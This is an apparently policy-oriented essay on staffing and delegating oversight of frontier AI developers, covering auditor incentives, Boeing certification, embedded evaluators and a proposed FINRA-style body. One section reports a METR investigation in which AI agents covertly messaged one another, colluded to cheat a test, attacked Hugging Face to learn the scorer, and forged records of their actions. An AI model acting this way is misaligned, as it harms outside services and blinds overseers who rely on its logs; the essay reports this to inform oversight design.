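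Anyone could ask for the auditor's name and notice if a company had missed the first date. Other breaches would be much harder to see. If a company gave its auditor incomplete logs, only the company would know, unless the auditor spotted the gap. If the committee read a serious finding and did nothing, only its members, the auditor and some managers would know, and the company pays all of them. The wording does not require any of them to tell the government or the public. Outsiders would find out only through a leak, or through an accident that the missing safeguard should have prevented.

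The Accord sets no penalty either, but a company that breaks it could still face indirect legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. Someone harmed by an AI agent might then argue in court that a careful developer would have had an outside auditor.

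Shareholders may have stronger leverage because they can sue directors. Several of the signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable if they never try to monitor a central risk or if they ignore clear warnings about it. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Given this risk, lawyers will tell an Accord committee to act if it receives an alarming audit. But shareholder suits compensate the company, not the people it injured. They also give directors a reason to prefer hearing bad news by phone rather than in writing.

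### Nvidia's reversal

In November 2026 the board of one signatory, Nvidia, reversed a decision under political pressure. Orton's (2026) *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* reports that Huang had resigned as chief executive after reports of affairs, one of them with a woman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board turned down his offer to return, but days later, on 23 November, it voted unanimously to reinstate him. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump had publicly called for his reinstatement and that Vice President JD Vance had made the case to the board. Trump said afterwards that the directors had done "what we wanted them to do".

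Trump's account makes him look good, and the directors had another motive, since the shares rose by more than 31 per cent that day. The decision also wasn't about AI safety. But in both this case and OpenAI's, directors who clearly had the right to keep a chief executive out gave in within days to people who had no vote on the board. The Accord's signatories made their promises to the same White House that put pressure on Nvidia.

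In a smaller change, Nvidia revised who its new chief compliance officer would report to. It first said the officer would report to a board committee (Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*). A week later it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Compliance Chief to Report to CEO Huang and Board* quotes Adrian Balfour, the head of an advisory firm, who considers this double reporting line normal. What matters to him is which of the two can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay.

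### A permanent staff for the board

The same test applies to anyone who gathers facts for a safety committee. Suppose the committee has four members who each give it two days a month, or 96 days a year in total. The earlier staffing calculation assumed four major models a year, each needing 30 person-months of specialist work, which comes to about 2,400 working days. If the members did nothing else, they could do 4 per cent of that work. They will therefore rely on summaries, and unless they have staff, the managers they oversee will write those summaries.

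A board's staff can be much smaller than a regulator's because they look at only one company and can use its records. Six people might be enough: two who can test models, one who reads agents' logs, an investigator, a lawyer and an office manager. At €500,000 each, they would cost €3 million a year. Public regulators could rarely offer such salaries, but developers already pay them. The staff should not receive shares in the developer, because they would then gain from the releases they are supposed to question.

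The committee's staff would need standing access to test results and logs, so they don't have to ask the chief executive for each file. In the strict-board example, the chief executive began to volunteer bad results once the staff could find more than a third of them. The committee would also need to control its staff's jobs and pay. Its budget would need to be fixed several years ahead, much as the Oversight Board's is by Meta's endowment.

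With such a staff, OpenAI's directors in 2023 could have checked the memo's claims before they voted, prepared a statement with examples, and worked out who would run the company the next morning. A sudden inquiry might still have alerted Altman, but if the staff had already been reviewing the chief executive's reports to the board every six months, another review would not have alerted anyone.

A board's staff cannot make employees side with the board, and they may make the company's own safety team more guarded, since a frank email could reach the directors. They also cannot change who appoints the directors. A law could partly make up for this by requiring the staff to send the regulator any serious finding the company has left unfixed for 60 days. Even an office as small as the one in Brussels could read a few such findings a year.

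## Private auditors, embedded evaluators and an industry-run regulator

A small public office could also oversee more with the same staff by letting private auditors examine the developers while officials check the auditors. American regulators already do this with company accounts and radio equipment. Whether it would work for AI depends on which audits the state delegates, who pays the auditors, and whether officials still know enough to recognise a bad audit.

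### Which audits the state should keep

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A government can do one step itself and delegate another. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors. In aviation, officials take a large part in all three steps.

Stein and colleagues first judge how critical an audit is by the harm, uncertainty, secrecy and checking costs involved. Officials, or auditors they appoint, should do the most critical audits. The rest should go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access, which usually means private firms when there are many audits to do. Letting a company choose its own auditor is safe only if people understand the risk well and the test is standard.

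Under this approach, private auditors would do most checks of an AI developer's management and security, and would run standard tests that need only a model's outputs. Officials would keep the tests that require access to a model's inner workings or that concern threats to national security, such as a model's ability to help with weapons.

The evidence for this scheme is weak. It covers how nine industries, mostly American, divide the work, and the scheme assumes that an arrangement suited to its industry also works well. Handing the management checks to private auditors may also be riskier than it sounds, because several of the worst failures of 2026 were failures of management, such as OpenAI's late warning to Australia. Private auditors can check management in other industries because those industries have settled rules for it, but AI has few.

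### Auditors in Gujarat

An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires and pays it. The pollution control board in Gujarat, where extra inspections did so little, also had this problem. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to hire auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the board. Before the experiment, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Measuring the pollution properly cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing their numbers.

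Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
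- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat the measurements from one visit in five.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. According to a longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), one standard measure of water pollution fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150. Doubling the number of inspections had about half as much effect on pollution, and even that could have been due to chance.

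Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from how the researchers chose, paid and checked the auditors, and did not depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers made these changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

The repeat measurements cost about $180 per plant a year, and doing the audits properly cost about $400 more than before. The board's own staff would have had little extra work, since they could assign auditors with a spreadsheet. In 2015 the board began requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted checks on the auditors' work (J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*) and fees fixed in advance (3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation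 in India*).

### What an AI scheme could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a fixed sum and pay the auditors itself. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of €2 million a year from one developer, and thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of losing the contract if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault then costs it €800,000 on average. If officials recheck one audit in five and spot a missing fault half the time, they catch 10 per cent of dishonest reports. The penalty would have to exceed €8 million, or four years' profit, before hiding the fault became less profitable than reporting it. If the regulator chose and paid the auditor, reporting the fault would cost the auditor nothing, and a much smaller penalty would deter careless work.

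Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas in Gujarat more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed. If six organisations were capable, but two did other business with the developer and another lacked a security clearance, the regulator could draw from only three. It could instead choose the auditor directly, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

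An AI audit is in one respect easier to repeat than a pollution audit, because a developer can save a model and its logs exactly as the first auditor saw them, while smoke disperses. A second team would sometimes find what the first had missed, but it would not find a log that the developer had withheld from both teams.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows a new model's true level of risk. Duflo and colleagues describe an idea from the economist David Rahman that avoids this problem. An employer who doubts a cashier can secretly add $20 to the till and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. This was impractical in Gujarat because the board would have had to ask plants to pollute more. An AI regulator could plant fake breaches in a developer's logs and pay auditors according to how many they found.

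### The Boeing 737 Max

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Until 2009, the FAA chose the Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. Boeing then took over choosing them, and they reported to Boeing managers. A panel of international aviation regulators later found that about 45 FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, or one official for every 33.

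The 737 Max entered service in 2017 with a new system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. The original design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later increased this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. The FAA had handed much of the review of MCAS to Boeing, so the agency's own engineers were not following the design closely when it changed. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

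MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people. The international panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The employees acting for the FAA also had divided loyalties. In an internal Boeing survey cited in a House committee's 2020 report, 39 per cent of them perceived undue pressure.

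More FAA staff might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. But engineers who had followed the test flights themselves would have been harder to deceive.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. It also barred the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until its own staff had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. This is a good rule for AI too. Officials would examine a new kind of safeguard themselves, then let private auditors check later uses of it. Stein and colleagues found that regulators in several industries had handed over work in this order, as they learned enough to write standard rules. But each new frontier model tends to bring something officials have not seen before, so they could hand over less. They would also need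 to hear about changes to safeguards, because one they approved in March may work differently by June.

### How many officials delegation still requires

Stein and colleagues estimate that the American government has fewer than 30 staff for auditing company accounts, and fewer than 30 for radio devices. These officials mostly approve auditors and check their procedures. But the accounting figure understates how many people it takes to oversee private auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up a private nonprofit corporation to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate bad audits and impose fines. It employs several hundred people, too many to be included in a count below 30.

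The earlier calculation for five developers can give a rough staffing figure for AI. Suppose private evaluators replace most of the standing teams, and the regulator keeps three people per developer to deal with them. Suppose also that officials do half of the specialist testing themselves, because it concerns weapons or a model's inner workings, and repeat a fifth of the rest.

| Work | Staff if officials do everything | Staff if private auditors do part |
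|---|---|---|
| Following each developer | 75 | 15 |
| Specialist testing and rechecks | 60 | 36 |
| Approving, assigning and paying auditors | 0 | 4 |
| Legal work | 15 | 15 |
| Secure computing | 15 | 15 |
| Managers and support | 33 | 17 |
| Total | 198 | 102 |

Delegation roughly halves the staff in this example, to 102, but that is still far more than the 35 to 40 people in Brussels who supervise the most powerful models. If private auditors did all the first tests and officials only repeated a fifth of them, the total would fall to about 73. The remaining 12 specialists would spend their time repeating other people's tests and might gradually lose the ability to design their own. The FAA's experience suggests that cutting those 29 posts would be a poor way to save money.

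### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what private evaluators can find out inside a developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits for 25 such investigations would be worth about as much as CAISI's annual appropriation.

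The team established a lot about what the agents had done. The agents were taking a computer-security test, and many had unknowingly received impossible tasks. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store and worked together to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

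METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it nearly everything. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its records had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A public inspector could use the same method on any developer's logs.

The return visits helped METR correct a mistake. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit it had about 1,300, and it was only then that METR discovered that a word it had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents. METR had no power to demand the return visits or the extra records, both of which OpenAI offered.

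METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents' conduct was part of a wider pattern, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down. The investigation therefore provides a lot of evidence about what the agents did in July but very little about whether OpenAI is safer now, which matters more for effective oversight. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

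OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts marked in the report. METR stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing choices. An official with a legal right to return would have less reason to be this cautious.

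Another limit would also apply to a public team. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR caught several of the model's mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### What evaluators have received since September

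On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding evaluators. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face begin much earlier, and many risks depend on how the company monitors its models. Apollo evaluates models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept the argument, but the July attack supports it.

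Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than its auditing fee if it displeases Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

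METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Without customer data, they will struggle to check whether a model that behaves well in tests also does so in ordinary use.

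Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public but may not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

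OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for less than Altman promised. The agreements are a first phase, so the assessors may get more access later.

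### State laws and a regulator modelled on FINRA

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo outside audits. Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which could have exposed bad auditors but would not have made developers hire good ones.

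In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report that within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

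In the table, a dash marks an unknown detail.

| Scheme | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | — | State legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from bodies the attorney general licenses | The developer | Whatever the certifier requires | The developer, by giving up its certificate; the attorney general, by withdrawing a licence |
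| California AB 1405, as introduced | The developer, from a state register | The developer | None of its own | The developer, unless another law requires the audit |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that use their own funds | Similar to an employee's for METR, with exceptions; less for others | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | — | Less than an employee's, according to Mowshowitz | OpenAI |
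| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Probably the industry, as with FINRA | Models up to 30 days before release | Developers at first; later the government |

Hassabis's plan is the only one of the six in which the developer would not choose its own evaluator, so it comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. A serious flaw is that the evaluator would test models 30 days before release. OpenAI told METR that about 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that it never meant to release. The evaluator would not have tested that model.

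FINRA also depends on things that an AI version would lack. American law requires most brokers to belong to it, and the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version would have no equivalent supervisor, because the SEC has little experience of testing AI models and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has tested them, has no power over developers. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single broker can threaten its budget by leaving, whereas an AI body would depend on a handful of developers.

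Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public members a majority on its board, though some critics fear that these members drift towards the industry's view. Nguyen and colleagues would rather separate the tasks. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Developers would commit funding and access, including access to internal models, for several years at a time, and could not withdraw one without the other.

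### Whether private bodies can hire what governments cannot

Private bodies can often move faster than governments. METR was inside OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, whereas the AI Office sent its questions in October. Private bodies can also ignore civil-service pay scales and, unlike the AI Office, hire people of any nationality. This is the best argument for giving them much of the work.

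But the evaluator organisations are still small. METR had about 30 staff when Gardhouse and colleagues compared it with the AI Office, so its six people at Anthropic would be a fifth of its staff. Giving each of five developers a standing team of 15 would take 75 people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, as METR's three did in July, but someone has to choose which ones.

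If developers fund the higher pay, the evaluator depends on them unless a public office collects and distributes the money. If donors fund it, they can stop giving. If a private body outbids AISI for ten specialists, the field gains nobody, and the government loses ten people who could have checked the private body's work. The extra pay helps only when it attracts people from the developers or from other fields. Evaluators can leave for a developer as easily as officials can, so Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers in evaluation and rules on conflicts of interest.

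Private bodies also lack legal power, and higher salaries would not give it to them. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, METR could tell the public but could not force Anthropic to restore the access. If the law guaranteed an evaluator's access, an official could order Anthropic to restore it and fine the company if it refused. A few lawyers could do that job if they had a colleague who could tell them which records METR could no longer see.
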